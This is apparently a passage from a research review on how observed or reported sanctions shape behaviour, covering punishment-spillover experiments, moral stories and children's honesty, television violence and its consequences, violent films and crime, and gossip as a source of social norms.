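A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem. Dickinson, Dutcher and Rodet (2015), in *Observed punishment spillover effects*, found that observed punishment can change behaviour in either direction. Their 2011 working paper, *Punishment History and Spillover Effects*, describes the experiment. Participants in groups of three could keep ten tokens or contribute them to the group. Contributing was better for the group as a whole but worse for the contributor. In one stage, half the participants had a 50% chance of a fine if they contributed fewer than five tokens. The others knew they could not be fined, but each saw whether a counterpart in a different group had paid a fine.

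Observers who had already played under the threat of fines contributed 2.6 tokens on average after seeing a counterpart fined. Those without that experience contributed only 0.9, and the statistical analysis suggests that seeing the fine made them less generous, at least in the first five rounds, perhaps because they thought the fines were unfair. Fifteen people both paid a fine and saw a counterpart pay one. On average, they contributed 0.4 tokens in the rounds for which they were fined, 2.4 in the round after paying, and 1.3 after seeing a counterpart fined. Watching thus seemed to have a little under half the effect of paying, though their contributions would probably have risen somewhat anyway from such a low starting point.

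Another comparison is more favourable to watching. When all participants faced fines, those who had previously only seen others fined contributed 5.3 tokens in the first two rounds, compared with 4.3 for those who had already played under the threat of fines. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but there is no sign that the observers were worse prepared.

An employer who disciplines one worker in front of the others relies on the same effect. Dickinson and colleagues discuss a 1986 experiment by Schnake in which students saw a co-worker punished for low output. The students learned from this that they could be punished too, whereas observers in the token game knew they were safe. Dickinson and colleagues also cite Trevino (1992) for the point that enforcing a rule employees consider useless may make their behaviour worse.

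### Seeing someone else rewarded

Observed rewards can backfire too. Suppose a shop assistant expects a bonus of $200 for working late, then sees a colleague get $1,000 for the same hours. With a learning rate of 0.5, her expectation rises to $600. If her own bonus is $400, she gets $200 less than she expects, whereas she would have got $200 more than she expected if she hadn't seen her colleague's bonus. She has learned from her colleague that working late pays, but her own bonus now feels like a loss.

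People will give up money rather than accept a smaller share than someone else. A player who rejects 10 cents because the other player would keep 90 ends up with nothing, and Zhang and colleagues connect such rejections with envy, anger and disappointment. But Bruning's experiment with children showed that disappointment doesn't always reduce effort. An employee who feels passed over may try harder or give up, depending partly on whether she thinks she could still get the larger reward.

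### What watching depends on

An observed sanction can replace a direct one only if the observer is able to do the same act. News of a banker's conviction for insider trading may change what a nurse thinks of bankers, but it can't deter her from insider trading if she has no inside information to trade on.

Observers also have to expect the same consequences for themselves. Burke's participants had good reason to, because each picture had the same odds of paying out for them as for the other player. A burglar who reads about another burglar's punishment won't expect the same if he thinks he is more careful. An employee who is friends with the manager won't expect to be disciplined like her colleagues if she knows the manager never disciplines friends.

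Finally, they have to care about those consequences. A child who wants the teacher's approval will learn more from seeing a classmate scolded than one who thinks the teacher is a fool, and a threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to be admired for going there. The same applies to direct sanctions, since a fine won't change the behavior of someone who doesn't mind paying it. But a direct sanction shows the learner what it is like, and the token game suggests that people who have experienced a sanction respond better when they see others receive it.

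## Do moral tales change what children do?

The belief that stories shape character is much older than psychology. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates complains that poets portray unjust people as happy and just people as wretched, and he would ban such stories from his ideal city. In the 1670s the English critic Thomas Rymer used the phrase "poetical justice" for the rule that a play should reward its virtuous characters and punish its wicked ones. Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* in this spirit in 1681, letting Cordelia live and marry, and his version was the standard one on the English stage for about 150 years. Joseph Addison thought the rule ridiculous, arguing in 1711 that good and bad fortune come to virtuous and wicked people alike, and that a tragedy loses its force if the audience knows virtue will win.

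Addison was objecting to bad drama, but poetic justice also involves the claim that people who see invented rewards and punishments will behave better afterwards. Adults have long told children moral tales on the same assumption. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) found no existing evidence that the classic tales about lying made children more honest, so they ran an experiment.

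### Owning up after a story

The researchers tested 268 children aged three to seven in two Canadian cities. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what toys were on it from their sounds, such as a quack for a duck. The last toy's sound was music from a greeting card, which gave no clue. The experimenter put this toy on the table, told the child not to turn around, and left for a minute, supposedly to fetch a storybook from her car. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked.

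When she came back, she covered the toy and read the child one of four picture books. In "Pinocchio", a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody believes him when a wolf comes, and it eats him and his sheep. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises his honesty. The control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. The experimenter then asked whether it is OK to tell lies, made the child agree to tell the truth, and asked whether the child had peeked.

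The researchers expected all three moral tales to work, but only the Washington story significantly increased confessions. Lying was about 18% lower than after the control story. A later paper by Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, reports that 50% of peekers told the truth after the Washington story and around 30% after the control. Lee and colleagues write that the children who heard about George were more than three times less likely to lie, which is misleading because their figure of 3.13 is an odds ratio. The odds here are the number of liars for every child who confessed, and they can fall by that much while half the children still lie.

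The George Washington story may have worked better than the stories about punished liars because it shows someone in the children's situation being praised for confessing. By the time the children heard a story, they had already broken the rule and had to decide whether to admit it, as George did. Pinocchio and the shepherd boy suffer when their lies are found out, but a child who thinks nobody saw her peek may not expect to be found out. Sai and colleagues suggest that children who hear about a punished liar may still worry about getting into trouble for the original offence. If so, the Washington story may have worked mainly by teaching children what could happen if they confessed, without making them value honesty more.

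Children seem to expect confessions to go badly. Butean (2020), in *Deception and attitudes toward deception*, asked Romanian children what a mother would do if a child confessed to spilling a glass of water on the carpet. Of the 230 who answered, 75% expected something unpleasant, usually a punishment. Under the learning rule from the previous section, praise for a confession would give such children a large prediction error, whereas punishment for a lie would not, because they already know that adults punish lying.

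### Changing the ending

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues read 60 other children an altered version of the Washington story in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father discovers the truth, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed that George lied. These children did not lie significantly less than the control group. The researchers concluded that the original story worked because it emphasised the good consequences of honesty.

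This clever experiment is a close human counterpart to changing a character's reward in a model's training text, but it also changes what the character does. George confesses in the original story and lies in the altered one, so children who heard the original also had a confession to imitate, however his father responded. A cleaner test would have used a version in which George confesses and his father says nothing, or one in which his father punishes him anyway. The experiment also compared the altered story only with the control story. A significant effect for one story but not the other is not enough to show that their effects differed.

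The experimenter's instructions are another problem. She asked children who had heard the original Washington story to be like George, and asked the others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. According to the paper, the procedure for the altered version was identical except for the story, which, taken literally, means she asked those children to be like a boy who had just lied to his father.

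These instructions may matter a lot. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, used the same kind of temptation with 383 children aged three to six. Stories increased honesty only when they showed honesty turning out well and the experimenter also encouraged the children to be like the main character. An adult who says "be like George" tells the child whom to copy and hints at what she would approve of, so the story may do little more than make her request memorable.

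### Attempts to repeat the result

Two Chinese experiments support the finding about praise. Sai and colleagues wrote new tales for five- and six-year-olds, based on traditional Chinese stories. In one, Guo Moruo confesses to picking his uncle's flowers, and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang lies to his father about having found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. Of the 36 children who heard the first story, 13 confessed. Only five confessed after the second, and three of the 36 children in the control group did. Nobody told these children to be like the character, so Ding and colleagues' condition can't always be necessary.

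Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, read the original Washington story to older children, aged 7 to 11, and then read the version with the altered ending to a second group. After the original, 79% were honest, compared with 60% after the altered version and 43% after the control story. The altered version was not significantly better than the control (p = 0.076), but its result was about halfway between the other two, so we can't conclude that the punishment had no effect. The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the control group and counts children as honest if they never peeked and truthfully said so, although a story told afterwards can't have stopped them from peeking.

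The result did not replicate in Romania. Butean tested 296 children aged three to six, closely following the second Canadian experiment but replacing George with a prince. About half of those who peeked confessed, and the story they had heard made no significant difference (p = 0.869).

Aydin (2024), in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, found the reverse pattern in Turkey. Among 176 four- and five-year-olds, "Pinocchio" was the only story that significantly reduced lying, and it worked significantly better than a story about the rewards of honesty.

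The table gives the percentage of children who told the truth. The Chinese figures for older children include those who did not peek, and the Turkish figures may too.

| Experiment | Children | Story with praise for honesty | Story with punishment for lying | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, 3–7 | about 50% | no significant effect | about 30% |
| Sai and colleagues | China, 5–6 | 36% | 14% | 8% |
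| Liang and colleagues | China, 7–11 | 79% | 60% (altered Washington story) | 43% |
| Butean | Romania, 3–6 | no effect of story | no effect of story | 49% across all groups |
| Aydin | Turkey, 4–5 | 50% | 72% ("Pinocchio"), 56% ("The Boy Who Cried Wolf") | 38% |

The Turkish result may have more to do with timing than with culture. Aydin told the stories before the guessing game, when a warning could still stop a child from peeking and so leave the child with nothing to lie about. Aydin does not report how many children in each group peeked, so "Pinocchio" may have kept children from peeking without making them more willing to confess. A story about a punishment may therefore work best before the temptation, and a story about a well-received confession afterwards. None of these experiments varied only the timing, so this is only a guess.

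Aydin's explanation is that young children respond to consequences they can see, and that Turkish adults often mention Pinocchio when they talk to children about lying. Romanian parents also use the story. In a separate survey of 59 families, Butean found that 78% had told their children a liar's nose will grow like Pinocchio's, which was the most common untruth parents reported using to make children behave. The threat only works if the child believes it, and a child who has lied before without their nose growing has good reason to doubt it.

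Even where praise in a story helped, most of the younger children still lied. Sai and colleagues tried to improve on this by having the experimenter tell children she would be happy if they told the truth. When she said this after the story about the flowers, 37% confessed, almost the same as with the story alone, compared with only 14% when she said it without a story. Surprisingly, a fictional uncle's praise did more than a promise to be pleased from a real adult who was in the room and talking about the child's own answer. However, children who heard no story also had less time between peeking and the question, which could explain part of the difference.

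### People and animals

Many moral tales are about animals. In a content analysis of best-selling American books for children aged three to six, almost 79% gave human traits to animals or other non-human characters. Larsen, Lee and Ganea tested in 2017 whether using such characters weakens a story's lesson. According to *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, the University of Toronto's summary of the study, each child had ten stickers and could give some to another child before and after hearing a book. One group heard a story in which human characters learned about sharing, another heard the same story with animals that behaved like people, and a third heard a book about seeds. The human version made the four- to six-year-olds more generous than the animal version did. Children who heard the animal version shared more afterwards if they thought of the animals as having human characteristics, perhaps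 because they saw the animals as more like themselves.

*Tails of truth* (2025), from the National University of Singapore, describes a similar result for honesty. Ding and three students told more than 200 children the cherry-tree story with a boy, an elephant or a rat as the hero. The version with the boy was most effective with three- and four-year-olds, but the character made no difference with five- and six-year-olds. The control group heard about a boy who did not confess. Sai and colleagues point out that many of the older children in this group confessed anyway, so the other versions had little room to do better.

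The result about sharing has been harder to repeat. In *The Animals in Moral Tales*, Russell and Cain (2022) gave 179 children aged three to seven one of four books, which had human or animal characters and were about either sharing or being busy. All four groups gave away more stickers after the story than before it, and the group that heard about humans sharing was no more generous than the rest. Because giving also rose after the books about being busy, the increase can't be credited to the lesson about sharing. Larsen and colleagues also used a comparison book, so a general increase can't explain their result. But with only one positive study, and no effect in another that covered a wider age range, the advantage of human characters remains in doubt.

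Russell's (2022) doctoral thesis, also called *The Animals in Moral Tales*, gives one reason to expect an advantage. It discusses what psychologists call the reader's dilemma, the problem of deciding which parts of a fiction are also true outside it. For example, one of the books about sharing features a young raccoon who learns to share food with friends. Children are supposed to learn that they should share, but not that raccoons wear clothes and bake cookies. Russell describes experiments in which three- to five-year-olds applied facts about cause and effect from realistic stories more often than from fantasy ones. The older children were the most reluctant to apply what they had learned from fantasy, apparently because they were better at recognising it. A child may likewise assume that a fictional punishment happens only to puppets.

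### Finding the moral

A child who takes a story seriously may still miss the lesson the adult intended. Russell describes a study in which the psychologist Darcia Narvaez and colleagues (1999) read moral stories to children and adults and asked them to choose the theme from a list. Eight-year-olds consistently chose wrong answers that resembled the events of the plot. Ten-year-olds did better, and adults had no difficulty. If an eight-year-old can't pick out a moral from a list, a four-year-old is unlikely to find it unaided. Most of the honesty experiments avoided this problem by using very plain stories and checking that the children understood them. Lee and colleagues then discussed lying with the children before asking about the toy.

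In another experiment, five- and six-year-olds matched themes better after an adult explained the important parts of the story. Realistic stories are also easier than folktales like "The Three Little Pigs". In later work, Narvaez found that ten-year-olds understood stories about setting aside self-interest better than stories about sensibly pursuing one's own interests, so moral themes may be easier to recognise than other themes.

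Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta (2008) showed kindergarten children an episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog* in which dogs are wary of a three-legged newcomer and later accept him. The programme makers wanted to teach tolerance of people with disabilities, but many of the children thought the lesson was about dogs. In stories like this, bad behaviour drives most of the action, and the reconciliation may take up only the last minute or two. A young child who doesn't connect the ending with what came before can instead learn in detail how to exclude someone.

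Jamie Ostrov, Douglas Gentile and Nicki Crick reported evidence for this in 2006 from a two-year study of preschool children. Those who had seen more educational media tended to show more relational aggression later, hurting others through relationships, for example by refusing to let another child join a game. The sample was small, and the children's viewing might have reflected other differences between families. But the explanation fits Bandura's finding that children learn a performer's acts whether or not someone punishes the performer at the end. It also explains why a well-meant programme might do harm without showing the violence that usually worries parents.

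### What children say and what they do

Some stories improve children's grasp of a norm, or their opinion of it, without changing their conduct. When Russell asked children to retell the books about raccoons and people, those who had heard about sharing gave more complex accounts and kept more of the central points than those who had heard about being busy. But they were no more generous with their stickers. In a 2016 study by Victoria Talwar and colleagues, which Aydin discusses, children who heard about honesty turning out well judged the character's truthfulness more favourably than those who heard about lying turning out badly, though a child who approves of a character's honesty can still lie.

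In Butean's study, 86% of the children said the fictional child who spilled the water would tell the mother, but about half of those who had peeked at the toy had just lied about it. Their answers about the fictional child were unrelated to whether they had lied themselves. Butean used only one question of this kind, and admitting to an accident is easier than admitting to disobedience.

All the honesty experiments also tested children within minutes of a single telling. Lee and colleagues and Sai and colleagues both left lasting effects to later research. A week later, a child may have forgotten George or face a parent who doesn't praise confessions. But children at home hear the same stories dozens of times, often with an adult to explain them, and many small effects might add up to something that wouldn't show up in a ten-minute session.

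## What happens when stories leave wrongdoing unpunished?

Adults choose moral tales for the lessons in their endings, but much of what children watch isn't meant to teach a lesson. Television characters hit, shoot and rob each other, often without being punished. If a story in which George Washington is praised for confessing can teach children that it is safe to confess, one in which a robber gets away might teach them that it is safe to steal. Researchers have mostly studied this through violence, which worries parents more than theft does and is easier to count.

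### Punishment on the screen

The best-known count is the National Television Violence Study, which researchers at several American universities carried out in the 1990s. Gladstone (1996), in *Tv Violence*, a report for NPR, notes that the cable industry's trade association paid for the study and that it left out sport and news. Leaving out news matters here because news reports often mention arrests and sentences.

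*Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001) describes the third year of the study, when the researchers sampled 3,212 programmes from 23 channels. They defined violence as physical force, or a credible threat of it, used to hurt a living being, and they included injuries from off-screen attacks. They trained 56 students for about 60 hours each to code every violent programme at three levels: the single exchange between an attacker and a target, the scene, and the whole programme.

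Coders marked a scene as containing punishment if the attacker expressed regret, another character condemned the violence, someone took peaceful action such as making an arrest, or a third party used force to stop it. For injuries, they recorded both the harm shown on screen and the harm the same act would do to a real person. If a piano fell on a cartoon cat and the cat walked away unhurt, the injury would score "none" on the first scale and "extreme" on the second.

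That year, 61% of programmes contained violence. According to a press report that Sikh Heritage Education reproduces, violent characters went unpunished 73% of the time, which is the study's most quoted figure. Victims showed no harm in 47% of violent exchanges and no pain in 58%, and longer-term effects such as grief or lost money appeared only 16% of the time. The Union of International Associations adds that fewer than 5% of violent programmes showed a peaceful way to solve the problem. Education Week (1998) reports that the researchers were especially worried about cartoons in which an attractive character uses violence that seems justified, does little visible harm and goes unpunished.

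The 73% comes from scoring punishment scene by scene, so a gangster who shoots people in four scenes and goes to prison in a fifth could count as unpunished four times. It does not mean that three-quarters of television villains went unpunished. Adults will probably connect the prison sentence with the shootings, but a young child may not, as the children who missed the point of the *Clifford* episode suggest. For a child who doesn't, the scene-by-scene figure may be more relevant.

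The programmes also presented much of this violence as justified rather than as wrongdoing. Hwang compared violent acts by clearly good characters with those by clearly bad ones. The programmes presented 64% of the good characters' acts and 5% of the bad characters' acts as justified, or about 29% of all these acts. Hwang found no appreciable difference between the two groups in how often their violence was rewarded or punished in the same scene, so a viewer could not have told heroes from villains by the immediate consequences alone. Motive was a much better guide, since good characters used violence to protect life in 57% of cases and bad characters in 6%.

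In later research, Smith, Nathanson and Wilson's *Prime-time television* found violence in roughly two out of three programmes at any time of day. *Moral clarity decreases as viewer age increases* examined moral cues in popular American children's television, such as a hero who does the right thing or a wrongdoer who is punished, and found that they become less clear in programmes for older children. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab describes an analysis of dialogue from 166,534 films released between 1970 and 2020, in which talk of killing and murdering became more common, though counting such words can't show whether the killers were punished.

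### Does the outcome make a difference?

The television researchers also collected 80 experiments that varied a feature of the violence and measured the effect on viewers. The US Federal Trade Commission's *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* (2000) summarises their conclusions. Viewers are more likely to learn aggression if the attacker is attractive, has a good reason or gains a reward. They are less likely to learn it if the attacker is punished, the violence is unjustified or the victim is visibly in pain.

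These conclusions give the direction of the effects but not their size. The best available estimate for observed punishment is still the 0.58 standard deviations from Malouff and colleagues, though their samples covered many kinds of behaviour besides violence. Haejung Paik and George Comstock's 1994 meta-analysis, the best known on television violence, combined 217 studies and found an average correlation of 0.31 between viewing violence and antisocial behaviour. That correlation is large for this field, but it averages over violence with every kind of ending, so it provides little evidence about whether the ending matters.

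Justification may matter as much as punishment. In a 1963 experiment by Leonard Berkowitz and Edna Rawlings, an experimenter insulted students, who then watched a film of a boxer taking a bad beating. Some had read a summary that described the boxer as a scoundrel, and others had read a more sympathetic one. Students who thought he deserved the beating later rated the experimenter more harshly. Both groups saw the same film, so the difference came from whether they thought the beating was deserved. The experiment measured aggression only by ratings on a questionnaire, but the target was a real person who had annoyed the students rather than a Bobo doll.

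Heroes combine several of these features. Hwang cites a 1983 experiment in which children who had watched violent superheroes were more aggressive immediately afterwards than children who had watched violent cartoon characters who weren't superheroes. In another study, children aged 7 to 12 most wanted to be like kind and helpful characters, whether or not those characters also used violence. So a well-liked hero whose violence goes unpunished may have more influence than a villain who escapes punishment.

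### The argument over media violence

Most research on violent media compares violent programmes or games with non-violent ones, or people who consume a lot of violence with people who consume little, without varying how the stories end. Psychologists have argued about the results for decades. This debate bears on unpunished wrongdoing because if violent stories don't affect behaviour, their endings are unlikely to have much effect either.

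Anderson and colleagues wrote in *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003) that by the early 1990s most researchers agreed the effect of violent media on aggression was "real, causal, and significant". The FTC summarises a theory by L. Rowell Huesmann and Leonard Eron, in which violent media affect children in three ways. Children copy what they see, they become more accepting of aggression, and they store "scripts", which are remembered plans of action that they follow in similar situations. In *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006), Brad Bushman and Huesmann tested a prediction from this kind of theory. Violence on screen should briefly activate scripts that viewers already have. Adults have more scripts, so the short-term effects should be larger in adults, and children have more left to learn, so the long-term effects should be larger in children.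 Their meta-analysis found both patterns. If the theory is right, an adult who is more aggressive ten minutes after a violent film has probably not learned a new norm from it.

Critics doubt that laboratory experiments measure aggression. Researchers can't let participants hurt each other, so they use substitutes. The American Psychological Association's media psychology division lists giving people hot sauce, ice water or bursts of white noise among the usual measures. Researchers can score the noise test by the loudness of the blasts, their length or some combination, and Malte Elson and colleagues showed in 2014 that different scoring methods could produce different results from the same data. Jeffrey Goldstein objected that many video game experiments measure aggressive play, which lacks any intent to harm. Jonathan Freedman suggested that violent films simply excite children more than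 quiet ones, or that children do what they think the researcher wants.

Comstock and Paik pointed out that nobody can retaliate in these experiments, which is a serious problem for research on sanctions. Someone who gives a stranger a blast of noise in a laboratory has the experimenter's permission and faces no punishment. Outside the laboratory, a person who has learned from films that violence is rewarded will soon meet people who hit back, and parents, teachers or police officers who punish violence.

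Researchers also disagree about publication bias. A small experiment needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals reject null results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the effect. Analysts can look for this by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder did so in 2017 with a large meta-analysis of violent video games by Anderson and colleagues. They concluded that after correction for bias, the effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small. They found little bias in surveys that compared players at a single point in time, but these can't show whether violent games make people aggressive or aggressive people like violent games.

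Long-term studies can help separate cause from effect because they measure viewing first and aggression later. The FTC describes one that began with 875 third-grade children in upstate New York in the 1960s. Those who preferred violent programmes at age eight were more aggressive at 19 and more likely to have committed serious crimes by 30. But J. Ronald Milavsky and colleagues, who followed several hundred children for three years in the 1970s, found that the link became small and insignificant after accounting for family background and earlier aggression. Huesmann replied that most of Milavsky's correlations were still positive, so they did not contradict his own. This is true, but both sides can cite the same numbers because this research has not found a large effect.

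Research on video games shows the same disagreement, with better data. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 long-term studies of more than 17,000 young people. Playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with a standardised coefficient of about 0.11, or 0.08 after they allowed for other differences between the players. The second figure means that a player one standard deviation above average in violent gaming was later 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive than expected. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a study of about 1,000 British teenagers. They had fixed their method and analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were, asked parents or carers about the teenagers' behaviour, and found no link between the two.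 However, the study measured both at a single point in time, and carers don't see everything teenagers do.

The two results conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a sample of 1,000 can easily miss a correlation of 0.08. An effect that small might also come from an unmeasured difference between players. Defenders of the effect answer that small influences add up when millions of people are exposed to them, while sceptics such as Christopher Ferguson think an effect this size is too close to zero to be worth much concern. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* linked violent television in the preschool years to antisocial behaviour in adolescence, but it is unlikely to change either side's view because it found the link only in boys and its design can't establish cause.

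The APA has tried to state a position that fits all this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does virtual violence provoke real rage?* reports that the APA's 2015 task force treated violent games as one risk factor among several. In 2017 Ferguson, Klisinan and colleagues, writing for Division 46, advised officials and journalists not to blame real acts of violence on games. In 2020 the APA revised its resolution to say there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour, according to Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020). But it kept the claim of a "small, reliable association" with milder acts such as yelling and pushing, as Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say* reports.

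Even the milder claim remains in dispute. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* revisited the task force's meta-analysis, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* summarises the result as no clear link between violent games and aggression in children. By contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024) accepts that the APA's wording is reasonable if people read it carefully, but argues that such statements have confused the public and that researchers should return to the question.

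### Violent films and assaults on the same night

Economists have looked for effects on crime itself. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) compared weekends when a violent blockbuster was in cinemas with weekends when none was. They estimated the daily American audience for films from 1995 to 2004, sorted the films using violence ratings from a website for parents, and compared the audiences with police records of assaults. They controlled for weather and season because rain, for example, might fill cinemas and empty the streets. They also predicted each weekend's audience from the following weekend's.

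Researchers found that assaults fell when more people went to violent films. For every million people who saw a strongly violent film, there were 1.3% fewer assaults between 6 p.m. and midnight and 1.9% fewer between midnight and 6 a.m. Mildly violent films had similar effects, and non-violent films had no significant effect. The researchers estimated that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They estimated that *Hannibal*, in which the murderer gets away, prevented 1,056 assaults on its opening weekend, when 10.1 million people saw it. Assaults did not rise again over the next three weeks, so people had not merely postponed them.

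Assaults fell in the evening because it's almost impossible to assault anyone while sitting in a cinema. If a million ordinary Americans spent half the evening there, assaults would fall by only about 0.17%. For this to explain the actual fall, people prone to violence must have been about seven times as common in the audience as in the population. That is plausible for strongly violent films, which appeal most to young men. The fall after midnight probably has more to do with alcohol, since few American cinemas served any. The effect was larger for assaults that involved drink or drugs. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could legally drink, as among those aged 17 to 20.

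None of this contradicts the laboratory experiments. In a simplified form of Dahl and DellaVigna's model, the effect of a film on assaults is

effect = x × (α − σ)

where x is the number of potential offenders in the audience, α is how much violence each commits after the film, and σ is how much each would have committed after whatever they gave up to see it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 such people would commit ten assaults after a night in bars, four after a comedy and six after a violent film. A laboratory compares the two films and finds that violence on screen adds two assaults. Police records compare the violent film with the night in bars and show four assaults fewer. Both are right.

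There is even a hint of the laboratory effect in the crime data. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should have reduced assaults after midnight by more. Based on the audience alone, assaults should have fallen by 3.1% per million viewers, but they fell by 1.9%. Dahl and DellaVigna think the 1.2-point difference may be due to arousal or imitation, though it could also be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the calculation depends on several assumptions. *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, which repeated the analysis for separate local markets, found that violent films were associated with less crime in some, more in others and no change in the rest.

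The film study measured how much violence was on screen, not who was punished for it, and it doesn't show what years of watching such films would do. But its main lesson, that the effect of a story depends on what it replaces, applies more widely. In a Canadian study that the FTC describes, children in a town that got television for the first time became more aggressive over two years, while those in two towns that already had it did not. Yet children in the town with a single public channel were about as aggressive as those in the town that also received the more violent American channels. Television may have changed the first town by taking up time that children used to spend on something else.

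### When does going unpunished teach permission?

Seeing an act go unpunished teaches viewers about its consequences only if they expected punishment. Bandura thought the children in his 1965 study copied the unpunished man so readily because they had expected him to be punished. After a hundred films in which gunmen go unpunished, viewers will no longer be surprised, though they may have learned only what to expect from films.

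It is unclear whether people apply such expectations to real life. George Gerbner and colleagues reported that people who watched more than three hours of television a day were more likely to see the world as mean and dangerous, which suggests that they drew beliefs about reality from fiction. According to the FTC, later research supported this in some cases but not in others. A person who does conclude that most attackers go unpunished may lock their doors more carefully rather than attack anyone.

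A story can also leave wrongdoing unpunished without implying that it is allowed. Hwang contrasts *The Terminator*, which presents violence as a good way to solve problems, with *Schindler's List*, which shows the devastation it causes. Many of the murderers in *Schindler's List* face no punishment on screen for any particular killing, but no sensible viewer concludes that the killings were allowed. The victims' suffering and the other characters' horror convey the norm instead. This agrees with the experiments in which viewers were less likely to learn aggression when the violence caused pain or lacked justification.

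The evidence that unpunished wrongdoing teaches permission is strongest when children watch an act they expect adults to forbid, nobody in the story suffers or objects, and the children can copy the act soon afterwards. The evidence for lasting changes in people's norms is much weaker, partly because the long-term studies recorded how much violence people watched but not how it ended. Someone who sorted stories only by whether the offender is punished would wrongly class *Schindler's List* as teaching permission, and might approve a cartoon in which a likeable hero beats up a thief who then goes to jail.

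## How do gossip and shared stories spread sanctions?

People also hear about wrongdoing and its consequences from friends, relatives and colleagues. Suppose one of four housemates stops paying his share of the bills. Two of the others complain about him to the fourth, who has been away, and mention that they no longer cook for him. She learns that the house expects everyone to pay and that the others stop cooking for someone who doesn't. Although she saw neither the offence nor the sanction, she can now join in by not cooking for him either.

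Researchers usually define gossip as talk about someone who is absent or unaware of the conversation, so it can be kind as well as nasty. In this example, the housemates report one sanction, the lost dinners, and impose another by complaining, which damages his reputation. Even if they hadn't mentioned dinner, the fourth housemate would have learned that people in this house speak badly of those who don't pay.

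### Learning the rules from gossip

Baumeister, Zhang and Vohs (2004), in *Gossip as Cultural Learning*, argue that gossip extends observational learning to events the listener never saw. For example, children can't safely learn the danger of playing in the street by trial and error, they rarely see a car hit another child, and an abstract explanation may not impress them. So parents tell them about a child who ran into the road and could never walk again. The parents don't want to harm that child's reputation, so this doesn't fit the traditional view that gossip is a form of aggression.

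People can learn social rules by hearing about someone else's punishment, just as they can learn from hearing about a car accident. Baumeister and colleagues cite a 2001 study of rules about relationships, in which participants had learned 18% of the rules through gossip. One participant had learned not to date more than one man at a time after hearing unpleasant comments about a girl who did, and those comments seem to have been the girl's only punishment.

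Baumeister and colleagues also surveyed 58 students, who described the most interesting gossip they had heard in the past week, month and year. The students said they had learned something they could use in their own lives from 64% of the 172 stories. Of the 88 lessons the researchers could classify, 82 were general rather than about a particular person. The more negative emotions a story provoked, the more likely students were to say it had taught them something.

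Some of the students' lessons were evaluations, such as "Betrayal is horrible". Others described consequences, such as "Infidelity will eventually catch up with you", which might lead one listener to be faithful and another to be more careful. The survey did not test whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. It also asked for the most interesting gossip, which the researchers acknowledge probably made gossip look more instructive than it usually is.

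The anthropologist Robin Dunbar thinks gossip is mainly a way of maintaining relationships. Apes do this by grooming each other, and Dunbar proposes that talk replaced grooming in humans because their groups grew too large for it. When he and his colleagues listened to conversations in public places, about two-thirds of the talk was about social topics, but very little was open criticism. Jolly and Chang (2021), in *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, cite an estimate of only 5% for talk used to police other people's behaviour.

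Two people who are upset by the same news may well grow closer. This weakens Baumeister and colleagues' objection that gossip usually makes people feel bad, whereas growing closer to someone normally feels good. The 5% figure also doesn't show that gossip teaches few norms. Jolly and Chang put the average person's speech at about 16,000 words a day, and 5% of that is 800. A new employee may need to hear only once that a colleague lost her job for lying about her expenses.

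### Gossip in group games

Jolly and Chang tested whether people learn from gossip about behaviour they can't see. Their 954 participants played an online game in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 points and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each point a player contributed earned the group 1.5 points but returned only 0.25 to that player. If all six contributed everything, each ended the round with 150 points, but a player who kept everything while the other five contributed everything ended with 225.

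The researchers arranged the players in a ring. In some games, players saw everyone's contributions, and in others they saw only those of their two neighbours. In about half the games of each type, players could also exchange two short private messages per round with the person opposite. In the games with a restricted view, that person could see the contributions of the two other players they couldn't. Players chose what to write about, and they discussed other players in 22% of messages when their view was restricted and in 15% when they could see everyone.

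The messages conveyed what the unseen players were doing. When those players had contributed more in one round, participants contributed more in the next. With messages, this effect was larger by about one point for every ten that the unseen players had contributed. Messages also affected whom participants wanted to play with again. For every ten points an unseen player contributed on average, participants' ratings of that player rose by about 5 points out of 100 in games with messages and 1.4 in games without.

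But this game had no fines or exclusions, so players could pass on what someone had done but not how that person had been punished for it. The results also imply that hearing about a selfish player made people slightly more selfish. If the housemates had said only that he never paid, without showing that they minded or had done anything about it, the fourth housemate might reasonably have stopped paying too.

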